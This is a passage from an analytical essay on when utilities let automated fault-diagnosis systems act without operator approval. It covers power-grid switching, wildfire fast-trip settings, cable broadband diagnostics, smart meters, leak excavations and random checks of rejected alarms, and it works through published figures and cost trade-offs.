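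The experiments also differ from the field in how often the software fails. The AutoCAMS aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, all within a few hours. In a control room, a reliable system might be wrong once a year, and people seem to watch such systems less closely. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes a study of alarms that caught 87%, 98% or 99.7% of critical events. Participants noticed fewer of an alarm's misses when the alarm was more reliable. This result is not settled, because other studies found that people adjusted their monitoring almost perfectly to the system's reliability.

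A better alarm can make the plant safer even if people become less watchful. Onnasch and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies in which people and alarms together detected more events as the alarms became more reliable. People did worse with an alarm than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. In their own experiment, Onnasch and colleagues had 65 students monitor engine gauges, some without an alarm and the rest with alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures. All the groups with alarms did better on this task than the group without, but those with the least reliable alarm had to pay more attention to the gauges and did relatively worse on another task.

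Real interventions also take much more effort than the simulated ones. In the 2014 experiments, acting on an alarm took a click or two, while sending a crew involves phone calls, costs and possibly complaints. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated how readily people act on alarms they believe. An operator who has to justify each dispatch might check more often, or might wait even when a delay is dangerous.

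Finally, the participants could always find out the truth. In AutoCAMS the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and in the chemical plant the image was never wrong. At the test site in Liberty, by contrast, microphones on the road failed for two weeks to confirm a real leak. A careful operator with evidence like that can reject a correct diagnosis without making any of the errors in these experiments.

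## Power network records with and without operator approval

Experiments on reviewers last a few hours and use simulated plants, but power companies have records from real networks, where FLISR software has worked with and without an operator's approval. One California company also uses protective settings that disconnect a line at once, and a crew normally inspects the line before power returns.

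### Restoring a feeder switch by switch

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Suppose that switches A and B divide a feeder into three sections with 333 customers each. A circuit breaker connects section 1 to the substation. At the far end of section 3, a tie switch could connect the feeder to a neighbouring one, but it normally stays open. If a tree brings down a wire in section 2, the sequence is as follows:

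1. The breaker opens, and all 999 customers lose power. It usually closes again once or twice in case the fault has cleared, and then locks open.
2. The software reads the sensors along the line. Fault current passed the breaker and switch A but not switch B, so the fault must be between A and B.
3. The software opens A and B, which isolates section 2.
4. It closes the breaker, and section 1 has power again.
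5. It closes the tie switch, and section 3 receives power from the neighbouring feeder.

The 333 customers in section 2 wait for a crew, which now knows roughly where to look. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), the switching typically takes less than a minute if the software does it alone, but can take five minutes or more if an operator has to approve the plan.

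The software already makes some of the checks an operator would make. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, a guide to one such product, describes how the program confirms that the breaker has locked open and calculates whether neighbouring feeders can carry the extra load. The program also checks for safety tags, grounding equipment and crews on the line, any of which may rule out restoring power. These checks depend on somebody having entered the tag or the crew's position.

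### What a wrong fault location would do

Suppose the sensor at switch B wrongly reports fault current. The software then places the fault in section 3, opens B and closes the breaker to restore power to sections 1 and 2. The downed wire in section 2 is live again until the breaker reopens. Section 1 then loses power a second time, and section 3 stays off although nothing is wrong with it.

If the sensor at switch A misses the fault current instead, the software places the fault in section 1. It leaves the breaker open, opens A and closes the tie switch. The neighbouring feeder now supplies the downed wire, so its breaker trips too and customers on both feeders lose power. In both cases the protection soon disconnects the fault again, but the extra surge strains equipment, and the wire is briefly live while people nearby may assume it is dead.

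To reject either plan, an operator needs evidence from outside these sensors, such as a call from someone who has seen the tree, a crew's report, or smart meter readings that show which homes have no power.

### The comparison of 266 operations

The U.S. Department of Energy collected results from five utilities that had installed FLISR with help from federal grants. The utilities reported 266 operations between April 2013 and March 2014. The study compares switching that required operator approval with fully automatic switching.

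| | Operator approval | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer minutes lost, estimate without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer minutes lost, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automation did better on both measures, but by 20 percentage points for customers and only 6 for minutes. This is probably because the industry counts only interruptions that last about five minutes or longer, so a short delay for approval can make an interruption long enough to count.

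In the example feeder, suppose the repair takes an hour and all 999 customers would wait for it without FLISR. Automatic switching within a minute leaves 333 interrupted customers, a reduction of 67%. An operator who approves the plan after four minutes gets the same result. If approval takes ten minutes, all 999 customers count as interrupted and the reduction is zero, although customer minutes fall by 56%. The operators in the study cut the number of interrupted customers by 35%, so they presumably restored power to many customers within five minutes.

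Many states tie financial incentives to these counts, so a utility can gain a good deal by switching in four minutes instead of six, even though its customers would hardly notice the difference.

The difference in customer minutes gives a rough estimate of the approval delay. If operator-approved switching had saved 53% of customer minutes, as automation did, the total would have been about 840,000 minutes lower. If it had also spared 55% of customers a counted interruption, about 126,000 customers would have avoided one. Dividing the minutes by the customers gives just under seven minutes each, which is consistent with approval taking "five minutes or more".

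However, the two groups differ in more than approval. Without FLISR, the average interruption would have lasted 65 minutes in the operator group and 89 minutes in the automated group, so the outages were different. The mix of utilities also differed. Only CenterPoint Energy, in Houston, required approval throughout. NSTAR, in Boston, changed to full automation during the project, and the other three were fully automated. The operator group probably consists largely of CenterPoint's outages, which would make the comparison partly one between Houston and the other utilities' service areas.

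The baselines are also estimates, since nobody can observe how the same outage would have gone without FLISR. The study's headline savings of 270,000 customers and 38 million minutes are larger than the 208,000 and 18 million that follow from its tables. The study contains no explanation for the difference.

The study does not count how often the software isolated the wrong section or restored power to a fault, or how often an operator rejected a plan. This is its most serious omission for deciding whether approval is worthwhile, because readers can't weigh the service lost to approval against the errors approval prevented. If wrong plans were common and the operators caught most of them, approval might have been well worth seven minutes.

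### From operator control to full automation

NSTAR introduced automation in steps. At first, operators worked out the switching and carried it out by remote control. In the next mode, software proposed a sequence based on a computer simulation, and an operator had to approve it before any switch moved. In the last mode, the software acted alone. NSTAR tested all 166 of its automated loops in the approval mode and moved them to full automation in 2013.

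This approach lets a utility compare the software's plans with an operator's judgement on real faults, while the operator can still stop a bad plan. The study does not report how many plans NSTAR reviewed or how good they had to be. Evidence about any one loop must have accumulated slowly, because the five utilities were equipping well over a thousand feeders and reported only 266 operations in a year. An average feeder probably went several years between operations.

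A utility can pool the results from all its loops, but a good record on one layout may not apply to another. Southern Company, which operates in four southeastern states, needed 20 feeder templates, but its suppliers initially offered two or three. Simulation can fill some of the gaps in the record. Georgia Power, one of Southern's companies, built a simulator to test the software on many scenarios without field trials, and also used it to train operators.

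CenterPoint kept operator approval because it needed more experience to be sure the switches and central software worked properly and met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. In 2014 it planned to try full automation at a few substations before extending it.

That caution seems reasonable given the equipment problems elsewhere. In several places, NSTAR's radio network lacked the coverage to control the new switches. The utilities also found battery failures to be among the most common maintenance problems. An approval step would not fix either problem, because the operator depends on the same radios and batteries to see and move the switches.

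### Where utilities stood in 2025 and 2026

More than ten years after the federal study, some utilities are still testing FLISR before they let it act. DTE, a Michigan utility, began a five-year programme in 2023 to cover all 3,300 of its feeders. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026) describes how DTE first assessed fault locations by hand, then tested automatic location, and by February 2026 was also testing isolation in advisory mode. The last stage is restoration, which can put voltage back on a fault.

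DTE tests the software on past faults and compares its results with verified outage records. An estimated location passes if it is within 800 feet of the real fault or in the same protection zone, the part of the line that one protective device covers. The proposed switching must isolate the smallest possible section.

It makes sense to test the switching plan separately. An estimated location 800 feet from the fault is good enough for a crew driving along the road, but if there is a switch between the two points, the software could isolate the wrong section. When a result is missing or inaccurate, DTE looks for the cause in the network map, the communications, the field equipment or the algorithm. This should show which errors an operator could have caught and which would have misled the operator too. DTE has defined these measures, but the conference summary gives no accuracy figures.

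Elsewhere, FLISR covers only part of the network. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) reports that National Grid had about 9% of its New York customers on FLISR circuits in March 2025, up from 6.4% a year earlier, and aims for 60%. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, has installed FLISR on about 30% of its circuits.

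In the same article, Brian Deaver of the Electric Power Research Institute says the industry has no standard performance tests for FLISR. His institute is developing some, partly to increase operators' trust. He adds that feeders once received power only from the substation, but solar panels and batteries can now supply power at other points along them, which makes isolation and restoration much more complicated. A utility with years of good results may therefore have to test again as its customers add panels and batteries.

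### What lost service costs

The delay from approval is easier to compare with the harm from wrong switching if both are in dollars. Many American utilities use the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator to estimate what an outage costs customers. *Distributed Restoration System for Improved Distribution Grid Reliability* (Quinlan and Sharon, 2019) applies it to a three-section feeder like the one above. The presentation comes from S&C, which makes automated switches and so has an interest in showing large savings.

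| Length of interruption | Cost for one section of 333 customers | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | $15,412 | $46 |
| 30 minutes | $25,579 | $77 |
| 2 hours | $36,879 | $111 |
| 2.5 hours | $42,850 | $129 |

With manual switching, the healthy sections wait 30 minutes and the faulted one waits two and a half hours, for a total of $94,008. With automatic switching, the healthy sections wait 20 seconds and the faulted one two hours, because the crew finds the fault sooner. That outage costs $67,703, which is $26,305 less. (Quinlan and Sharon also report 55% fewer customer minutes, but the durations they show imply about 43%.)

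More than half the cost of a half-hour interruption arises in the first 20 seconds, presumably because the customer average includes some businesses whose machines stop at once and take time to restart. Neither automation nor an operator can prevent that part of the loss. After that, if the cost rises evenly up to the half hour, each further minute costs about a dollar per customer. Seven minutes of waiting for approval would cost the 666 customers in the healthy sections a total of about $4,800.

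Suppose a wrong plan cuts off 1,000 customers on the neighbouring feeder for half an hour, at a cost of about $77,000. Waiting for an operator who caught every wrong plan would be worthwhile if more than about 6% of plans were wrong. If the operator caught only half of them, the break-even point would be about 12%. Damage to equipment and danger to people near the wire would lower both percentages. DTE's tests, unlike the federal study, could show whether FLISR makes mistakes that often.

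Newer estimates assign a dollar value to the customer minutes saved. According to a federally sponsored study cited by T&D World, PG&E's FLISR avoided 391 million customer minutes, worth $828.8 million, or $2.12 a minute, at a cost of $194 million. Filsinger Energy Partners, which monitors PG&E's safety for California's regulator, gives a more recent figure in its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). PG&E estimated that new line sensors and smart-meter analysis saved 12 million customer minutes in 2025, worth about $37.6 million, or $3.13 a minute.

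A flat price per minute is convenient but probably overstates the cost of long outages. At $3.13 a minute, a two-and-a-half-hour outage would cost each customer $470, compared with $129 in the S&C example. Differences in the customers and the year of the estimate may explain part of the gap.

According to *ICE Calculator Case Study*, the utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent about $48.4 million on 1,200 automated switches and sensors for 174,000 homes and businesses, and initially expected 40% fewer outage minutes. Quinlan and Sharon cite savings of about $26.8 million a year, which would repay the cost in under two years. But most of that saving comes from being able to switch remotely, and much of it would remain if an operator quickly approved each action.

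### Disconnecting a line without approval

When wildfire risk is high, PG&E uses fast-trip settings that make the protective devices on its lines more sensitive, under a programme called Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS). A device then cuts the power automatically within about a tenth of a second of a fault. No operator could approve the action in that time, and a delay of even a few seconds could let a spark start a fire. Field staff normally patrol the line, however, before they restore power.

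The device detects that something is wrong but provides little diagnosis, so the patrol has to find out what happened and where. In terms of the earlier decision rule, PG&E isolates first and checks afterwards.

The programme can now cover about 46,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) reports 57 reportable ignitions in high fire-threat districts in 2025, the fewest since full records began in 2015 and about 58% below the average for the three years before the settings were fully in place. One of the fires reached 10 acres, compared with 11 such fires in 2024.

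PG&E attributes the recent decline mainly to EPSS and to planned shutoffs ahead of dangerous weather, so EPSS is not the only cause. The company also trimmed trees and buried lines, and the number of ignitions depends heavily on the weather. For protected lines in dangerous fire weather, PG&E reports a 69% lower ignition rate than in 2018–2020, after adjusting for how often such weather occurred. Filsinger Energy Partners repeat this figure in their main text but give 65% in their summary. PG&E also gave 65% for 2024, using a simpler count of ignitions on protected lines.

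PG&E is now testing even faster settings on ten circuits, for use only in the most dangerous conditions. In such conditions from 2022 to 2025, 11 ignitions occurred on lines whose devices had delays of more than 60 milliseconds, and 9 on lines with shorter delays. Those counts are hard to interpret without the number of lines in each group, but PG&E's laboratory work supports the physical argument for faster settings, since a faster trip reduces the energy of the fault by up to 55%.

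### The outages that fast-trip settings cause

In 2025, customers who lost power in an EPSS outage were without it for 137 minutes on average, which met PG&E's target of less than 165. Over the past few years, the average duration fell by 29% and the number of customers per outage by 15%, as PG&E sped up its response and divided lines into shorter segments. PG&E also now follows the weather more closely when it switches the settings on and off on inland circuits, many of which used to have them on all season.

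According to the monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, the average PG&E customer across its whole network lost power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025, excluding major storms. The monitor attributes the rise to EPSS, planned shutoffs and a shift of spending from reliability to fire prevention. Even after the improvement, PG&E was in the worst quarter of American utilities for reliability. The Paso Robles Daily News, in one of the affected areas, reports that some customers have had longer and more frequent outages because of EPSS.

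California's regulator requires monthly reports on how many schools, hospitals, medically vulnerable customers and customers who rely on wells are affected by each fast-trip outage. Wells matter because electric pumps stop working when the power goes out. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) explains that the company knows which homes have wells only if customers documented them when claiming a generator rebate. The regulator also asks what PG&E did to restore power within 60 minutes. PG&E replies that its target was to respond within 60 minutes, not to restore power.

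It is hard to tell how many of the outages were unnecessary. Crews found no cause for 31.9% of EPSS outages in 2025. Some of these may have been false alarms, but PG&E suspects that many were real contacts by a branch or bird that was gone before the crew arrived. After comparing the records with lightning data, the company assigned a cause to some outages that it would previously have called unknown. Its own work on the lines caused another 13.7% of the outages.

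The trade-off is clearer for a related system, Downed Conductor Detection, which also disconnects the line automatically. It monitors for the faint electrical signature of a wire arcing on the ground, which ordinary protection can miss. It caused 217 outages in 2025. After patrols and investigations, PG&E judged that 45 of them (21%) had probably prevented an ignition. The other 172 may include real faults that would not have started a fire, so the share of true alarms could be higher than 21%.

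If 21% is the right figure, disconnecting at once is better than doing nothing when an ignition costs more than about 3.8 times as much as a needless outage. PG&E simulated the fires that its sensors had prevented in 2025 and estimated an average loss of $0.5 million to $1 million each. A 137-minute outage costs each customer about $121, interpolating from the S&C example, or $429 at PG&E's price per minute. With these figures, disconnection breaks even at between 330 and 2,250 customers per outage. Dividing lines into shorter segments therefore makes false alarms more acceptable, because fewer customers lose power in each outage.

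This calculation leaves out the risk of a live wire electrocuting someone, and 17 simulated fires are too few to represent the rare fire that destroys a town. Accounting for either risk would strengthen the case for disconnecting.

### Patrols before power returns

The patrol accounts for much of the time without power. In 2025, PG&E tested a tool in three divisions that lets field staff check whether the weather is still dangerous. If rain has reduced the risk, they can restore power without a patrol and see whether the line trips again. PG&E counts 11 successful uses. Two of the outages lasted less than five minutes, and the other nine averaged 21 minutes, compared with the usual 137. The count covers only successes, so it does not show how often a line tripped again.

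For 1,000 customers, cutting an outage from 137 minutes to 21 saves roughly $53,000 at the S&C rates and $363,000 at PG&E's. Whether that saving justifies skipping the patrol depends almost entirely on how bad a fire could be. If an ignition would cost $1 million, the patrol would have to lower the chance of one by at least 5 percentage points to justify the wait. If an ignition could start a fire costing $1 billion, lowering the chance by between 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 2,800 would be enough. It therefore makes sense to require patrols in dry, windy weather and drop them after rain, as the pilot did.

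Patrols also miss faults. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed PG&E's investigations of 39 ignitions between March and September 2025. Five of the ignitions began when PG&E restored power to a line that was still faulted after contact with vegetation. In its own review of 42 cases over the year, PG&E found three in which a patrol had failed to perform as expected and power had returned to a faulted line. These counts don't give an error rate without the number of patrols, but they show that a line can still start a fire after a person has inspected it.

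PG&E responded with extra training and began looking for ways to make complicated circuits easier to follow. It also concluded that Gridscope, one of its new line sensors, would have been among the best ways to find the remaining faults before restoring power. A sensor can help the crew find the right stretch of line even when the fault isn't visible from the road. At the end of 2025, about 20,000 of these sensors covered only 5% of the lines in high-risk areas. PG&E planned to add 10,000 in 2026, which would raise coverage to 9%.

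## Records of wasted dispatches

Wasted dispatches include patrols that find no cause for an outage, visits by technicians who aren't equipped for the repair, and jobs that dig up sound pipe or replace working parts. Records of these dispatches can show how much a check beforehand would save, but they leave out many faults that nobody visited or found.

### Sending the right cable technician

A cable broadband company runs optical fibre to a neighbourhood node and coaxial cable from there to each home. Maintenance technicians repair faults in the shared cable, while service technicians repair faults inside a customer's home. According to Hu, Zhou and Yang (2024), in *TelApart*, companies usually send a service technician first if they cannot solve the problem by phone. The maintenance team investigates only if that visit fails and neighbours start to report similar problems.

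TelApart is software that tells the two kinds of fault apart before anyone travels:

1. The company polls every modem about every four hours. It records the signal-to-noise ratio and the transmission power, which a modem raises to overcome noise.
2. The software groups modems on the same node whose readings rose and fell together over the past day. It also groups modems that failed to reply at the same times.
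3. It checks each group for abnormal readings, using limits derived from past customer complaints.
4. It diagnoses a network fault if an abnormal group has more than five modems, and a home fault otherwise.

The company chose the limit of five because most of its amplifiers serve more homes than that. If a shared fault affects only four homes, the software will wrongly treat it as a home fault.

Hu and colleagues tested TelApart on 14 months of data from more than 70,000 modems of one American company. They also labelled about 800 faulty modems by hand and had the company's experts check the labels. TelApart's grouping matched the labels on whether two modems belonged in the same group for 91% of all pairs. After correction for chance agreement, the score was 0.83 out of 1. Both scores measure how well TelApart grouped the modems, not the share of faults it diagnosed correctly.

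Hu and colleagues compared TelApart's diagnoses with the company's own and estimated that 38.5% of dispatches had sent the wrong type of technician. This estimate assumes TelApart was right whenever the two disagreed. If TelApart also makes mistakes, the company's error rate was probably below 38.5% and the possible saving smaller. The table shows the size of both reductions, assuming that TelApart and the company make errors independently and that a second visit always solves the problem.

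| Assumed TelApart error rate | Implied company error rate | Visits per 100 faults, company's diagnosis | Visits per 100 faults, TelApart's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 139 | 100 |
| 10% | 36% | 136 | 110 |
| 20% | 31% | 131 | 120 |
| 30% | 21% | 121 | 130 |

TelApart saves visits only if it is wrong less than about 26% of the time. The company tried the software in the field and said it effectively separated the two kinds of fault, but gave no error rate.

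Customer complaints partly support the diagnoses. Customers reported problems more often than average during the faults that TelApart found, and the type of complaint tended to match the type of fault. But when TelApart found nothing wrong, the complaint rate was still at least 89% of the average. Many of those complaints may have had causes that the modem readings do not show, or TelApart may have missed faults.

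### Waiting to see whether a fault persists

Cable companies also want to repair faults before customers call, which requires alarms accurate enough to justify a visit. The fixed limits in industry guidelines are not nearly accurate enough. CableLabs, the industry's research laboratory, recommends immediate repair when a measure of signal distortion crosses a certain limit. Hu, Zhou and Yang (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Cable Broadband Networks via Proactive Network Maintenance*, applied this limit to a market with more than 60,000 modems. About a quarter of the modems crossed it on each of five sampled days, so following the recommendation would have required some 15,000 urgent repairs.

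Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) first presented their own system, CableMon, in *CableMon*. For each measure, it uses customer complaints to find the limit that best separates periods with many complaints from periods with few. The most useful measure was how much the signal-to-noise ratio varied over two days. Complaints were about 14 times as frequent when this variation was abnormal as when it was normal.

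In the main test, CableMon raised an alarm only if at least 8 of the last 12 readings were abnormal, so a single abnormal reading would not trigger a dispatch. Hu and colleagues set the limits using five months of records from 2019, then replayed the next three months to see which alarms coincided with a complaint. They applied the same kind of rule to two existing industry tools.

| Method | Alarms that coincided with a complaint | Complaints that coincided with an alarm | Complaint rate during alarms (average = 1) |
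|---|---|---|---|
| CableMon | 81.9% | 23.0% | 3.55 |
| Comcast's method | 23.5% | 2.2% | 1.18 |
| The company's own tool | 10.0% | 25.1% | 0.98 |

If the company sent a technician for every CableMon alarm, it would make about 12 visits for every 10 that matched a customer complaint. It would make about 43 with Comcast's method and 100 with its own tool. Customers complained slightly less often than usual while the company's tool indicated a fault, so its alarms were practically useless for deciding where to send technicians.

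The 81.9% is only a rough estimate of CableMon's predictive value. Real faults that nobody reported probably caused some of the alarms without a complaint. But an alarm counted as correct if any affected customer complained at any time before the readings returned to normal. The published figures imply a median of about 16 days between the start of a fault and the complaint, which is long enough for an unrelated call. Customers complained at a higher rate during alarms, so coincidence probably does not explain most of the matches.

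Waiting for eight abnormal readings takes at least 28 hours, which is a short delay for a fault that customers take two weeks to report but far too long for a severed cable. CableMon also missed 77% of complaints, so the company would still need to answer calls. Hu and colleagues accepted this because the company has few technicians and wants above all to avoid useless visits.

Nobody acted on the alarms during this test, so the claim that an earlier visit would have prevented a complaint is an assumption. The number of dispatches CableMon would avoid in practice is unknown.

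### Polling a smart meter before a trip

When a single customer reports a power cut, the cause may be a tripped breaker in the home. An electricity company with smart meters can check by sending a signal, called a ping, to the customer's meter. If the meter replies, it has power, and the problem is probably on the customer's side, though the outage may also have ended since the call.

A meter's failure to reply is more ambiguous, because either the power or the communications may have failed. Pinging the neighbours' meters helps. If they reply, the fault may be in the line to one house, and if they don't, the outage is probably larger. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Leveraging AMI Networks and Data* (2019), a guide based on utilities' experience, also recommends pinging the whole area after a repair, before the crew leaves. This can save a second trip by revealing a smaller outage hidden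 within the larger one.

Suppose 1,000 customers each report a power cut and 200 of the problems are in the home. If 95% of powered meters reply, the ping identifies 190 of these. Suppose it also wrongly clears 8 of the 800 real faults, perhaps because the voltage was too low for appliances but high enough for the meter. Needless trips fall from 200 to 10, which saves the company 76,000 dollars at the 400 dollars per visit assumed earlier. The ping is worthwhile unless each wrongly cleared fault costs more than 9,500 dollars. The company can lower that cost by asking customers to check their breaker and call back if the power stays off.

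Meters can also report a power cut with a "last gasp", a message they send as they lose power. CGI, a company that sells software for handling these messages, quotes a user who receives them from about 65% of meters. At that rate, an outage at one home would go unreported 35% of the time. If five homes lost power and their meters failed to report independently, the chance of receiving no message would be about 0.5%. The absence of messages is therefore weak evidence that a single house still has power, but fairly strong evidence that a whole street does.

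According to the Electric Power Research Institute, some meters cannot distinguish a brief interruption from a lasting one, and their false outage reports create so much work for operators that utilities often block the messages altogether. Electric Energy Online describes a two-step check designed by BC Hydro, a Canadian utility. A filter first removes duplicates, voltage dips and brief interruptions. The software then pings any meter whose report is still doubtful, and passes the report to the outage system only if the meter does not reply.

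Few of the trips that utilities count as avoided would have been wasted dispatches. In the Department of Energy's guide, Oncor, a Texas utility, reports almost 31.4 million orders completed remotely between March 2009 and December 2018, and Ameren Illinois reports 800,000 since June 2015. These orders include reading meters when customers move and switching power on or off for an account. Before smart meters, many of them would have required a visit, and the visit would have served its purpose.

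Oncor's mileage savings also appear to be calculated rather than measured. Its 157 million avoided miles come to exactly five miles per order, and its fuel savings imply 12 miles per gallon. Neither figure gives the cost of a visit that finds nothing.

In *Smart meters can reduce power outages and restoration time*, NEMA, an American association of electrical manufacturers, describes a utility in the Midwest that used its meters to eliminate almost all unnecessary trips for reported power cuts. NEMA does not name the utility, so readers cannot check this claim against the utility's records.

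Independent evidence on outages is more modest. *Can Digitalization Improve Public Services?* (Meeks, Pless and Wang, 2023) found that smart meters in Texas made power cuts shorter but not less frequent. This could be because utilities located faults faster or used crews better, but the result does not show how many trips the meters prevented.

A meter that has power can still be connected to a dangerous fault. In Australia, SA Power Networks looks for patterns in meter data that may indicate a developing problem, including one that customers have not noticed (*Smart meter data improving early fault detection*). It sends a crew to inspect and test the area, and advises customers to take care around metal taps until the crew has finished. The crew disconnects the power only if it finds a safety issue. The company warns that not every alert leads to a confirmed fault. A visit that finds no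 fault may still be reasonable, since the alternative is to leave people near a possible shock hazard.

### Excavations that find no leak

The same problem costs water companies more because they have to dig to reach the pipe. The acoustic method described earlier calculates a leak's position from the speed of sound in the pipe and the difference in arrival time at two sensors. A small error in either can shift the calculated position by more than the length of a normal excavation.

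Suppose two sensors are 500 feet apart, the leak is 100 feet from one of them, and sound travels at about 4,000 feet a second. If the sensors' clocks disagree by a hundredth of a second, the leak's estimated position is off by 20 feet. If the true speed is 5% lower than the speed used by the software, the error is about 8 feet.

An error in the speed of sound matters less when the leak is near the midpoint between the sensors, because the sound then reaches both at almost the same time. A technician can therefore get a much more precise second measurement, even without better equipment, by attaching portable sensors to two fittings closer to the suspected leak. With sensors 100 feet apart and the leak 45 feet from one of them, the same 5% error moves the estimate by about three inches.

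For the leak on Kincaid Court, the software's estimate had a margin of 25 feet either way. If that margin is a 95% interval and errors follow a normal curve, an eight-foot hole centred on such an estimate would expose the leak only about 25% of the time. A second measurement with a margin of five feet would raise this to 88%, so fewer digs would be wasted.

Locating a noise more precisely does not help if a leak isn't causing it. In Sydney, crews confirmed leaks or main breaks at 54 of 72 suspected spots, so up to a quarter had neither. At Wahroonga, technicians found neither a leak nor a faulty valve at four of ten spots, so digging at all ten without checking would have opened several holes over sound pipe. The on-site check could rule these spots out because it included other evidence, such as whether a nearby school was using water. A second acoustic measurement alone could have located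 a noisy pressure valve precisely and still led to a useless excavation.

An excavation can also miss a real leak. If the crew at Liberty had stopped digging when it saw that the top of the pipe was dry, it would have filled in the hole and recorded a false alarm.

### Parts removed with no fault found

Aircraft mechanics and wind-turbine technicians often respond to a fault by replacing the suspect part and sending it to a workshop. If the part passes its tests, the workshop records "no fault found". The owner has by then paid for labour, transport, testing and a spare, and perhaps for a delayed flight or an idle turbine. Technicians visiting an offshore turbine may also have needed a boat and several hours of calm weather.

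In a paper presenting a diagnostic tool for cable networks, Holobinko reports that cable companies also replace modems, set-top boxes and cables to the home unnecessarily when the fault is elsewhere in the network.

A part that passes its test may still have caused the fault. Some electronic units fail only when they are cold or vibrating, and work perfectly on a warm, steady test bench. The test may also not cover the function that failed. In other cases the fault was real but the diagnosis named the wrong part. For example, the problem may have been a loose connector, which the mechanic fixed without noticing by unplugging the old part and plugging in the new one.

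Suppose that 60 of 100 removed parts are faulty and the workshop's test detects 70% of faulty parts. The test then finds 42 faults and passes 58 parts, of which 18 are faulty. Counting every passed part as a needless removal gives a rate of 58%, when the true figure is 40%. If the workshop returns all 58 parts to stock, almost a third of them may fail again.

Tracking parts by serial number can help to find these 18 faulty parts. If 60% of the faulty parts and 5% of the healthy ones come back within a year, about 11 faulty parts and 2 healthy ones will return. A part that has passed the test after each of two removals is therefore much more likely to be faulty than one that has passed once, and the workshop should test it for longer, or under heat and vibration.

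A check before removal can prevent some of these cases. The technician can reseat the connectors, measure the wiring or swap the part with an identical one nearby to see whether the fault moves with it. The software can save the temperature, vibration and electrical readings from the moment of the fault so that the workshop can reproduce them.

### Faults that leave no record

A visit that finds no fault may only mean that the crew came at the wrong time. Hu and colleagues recall a village in Wales where every household's broadband failed each morning for 18 months. Technicians came repeatedly and replaced cables without solving the problem. Outside experts traced the failures to an old television that came on at the same time every day.

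If a fault is active 10% of the time, three visits at random times will all miss it 73% of the time. Visits during normal working hours may miss it even more often if the fault occurs at night or in the rain. A persistence rule can also reject this kind of fault. If a modem reports every four hours and the interference lasts one hour a day, at most about 2 of the last 12 readings will be abnormal. CableMon measures variation over two days, which may partly avoid this problem because one short disturbance can affect the measure for as long as it stays in the window.

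Crews also miss active faults, as some of PG&E's patrols did before power returned to damaged lines. The field record then lists a correct diagnosis as a false alarm. If engineers use these records to adjust the software, they will make it less sensitive to the faults that crews find hardest to see.

Customer complaints do not fill the gap, because they undercount faults, especially small ones. In more than 90% of the network faults that TelApart diagnosed, at least nine in ten affected customers did not call. If each affected customer has a 10% chance of calling, 53% of faults that affect six homes will go unreported, but almost every fault that affects 50 homes will produce a call. In an earlier study of more than 77,000 cable devices, Hu, Zhou and Yang found that users on persistently error-prone parts of the network did not report more problems, possibly because they had become used to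 poor service.

The largest gap usually comes from alarms that analysts reject at their desks. Suppose software raises 1,000 alarms, 300 of them real, and analysts send crews to 320.

| Analysts' decision | Real faults | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a crew | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Reject the alarm | 60 | 620 | 680 |

Crews visit only the alarms in the first row, so the company knows that 75% of its dispatches found a fault. It learns that the analysts rejected 60 real faults, or 20% of the total, only if those faults later become obvious.

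A company that judges its analysts only by wasted dispatches can make this worse. If the analysts become more cautious and send crews to 200 alarms, of which 180 are real, the share of successful visits rises to 90%, but the real faults they reject double to 120. At the costs in the water example, the 60 extra missed faults cost 2.4 million dollars, while avoiding 60 needless excavations saves 480,000 dollars.

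### Inspecting rejected alarms at random

The company can estimate the missing number by sending technicians to a random sample of the rejected alarms. In the example, inspecting 68 of the 680 would cost 27,200 dollars at 400 a visit. On average, technicians would find 6 real faults. Multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of 60, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20 to 125.

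Even this rough estimate would be enough to change the policy. With the costs used earlier, a technician's visit is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. The estimated chance for rejected alarms is 9%, with a lower limit of about 3%, so analysts should send a technician to many of the alarms they now reject. Finding 6 leaks early would also be worth far more than the 68 visits cost.

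Showing that rejection is safe takes more work. If technicians inspected 68 rejected alarms and found no faults, the true share of rejected alarms with real faults could still be as high as 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 370 inspections with no faults found. A company with few alarms may need several years to collect that many, and may have to start again if it changes the software.

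It could inspect some kinds of alarm more often than others, for example by visiting one in five of the borderline rejections and one in 50 of those that looked clearly false. Each fault found in the first group would then count as five, and each in the second as 50. This concentrates visits where faults are more likely without distorting the total, as long as selection within each group is random. If analysts choose which cases to inspect, they will probably pick the ones they already doubt, and the results will be a poor guide to the rest.

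The technicians should not know that an analyst has rejected the alarm, since they might then look less carefully. They should visit soon after the alarm, before an intermittent fault disappears, and use a different method from the sensor's. If a sensor raises the same alarm again after a visit that found nothing, a second visit can show whether the first one missed something.

The form that crews fill in affects the result too. A choice between "fault" and "no fault" leaves no room for a fault that had cleared, a different fault from the one diagnosed, or a test the crew could not complete. Crews often put such details in the comments. iTnews' *Essential Energy turns to AI for safety inspections* reports that analysts at Essential Energy, an Australian power company, found the most useful information in the comments instead of the structured fields. Before deployment, the company expected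 its new software to recognise safety-related information in 76% of cases, compared with 59% for its existing rules, so a person should probably still read the comments on disputed cases.

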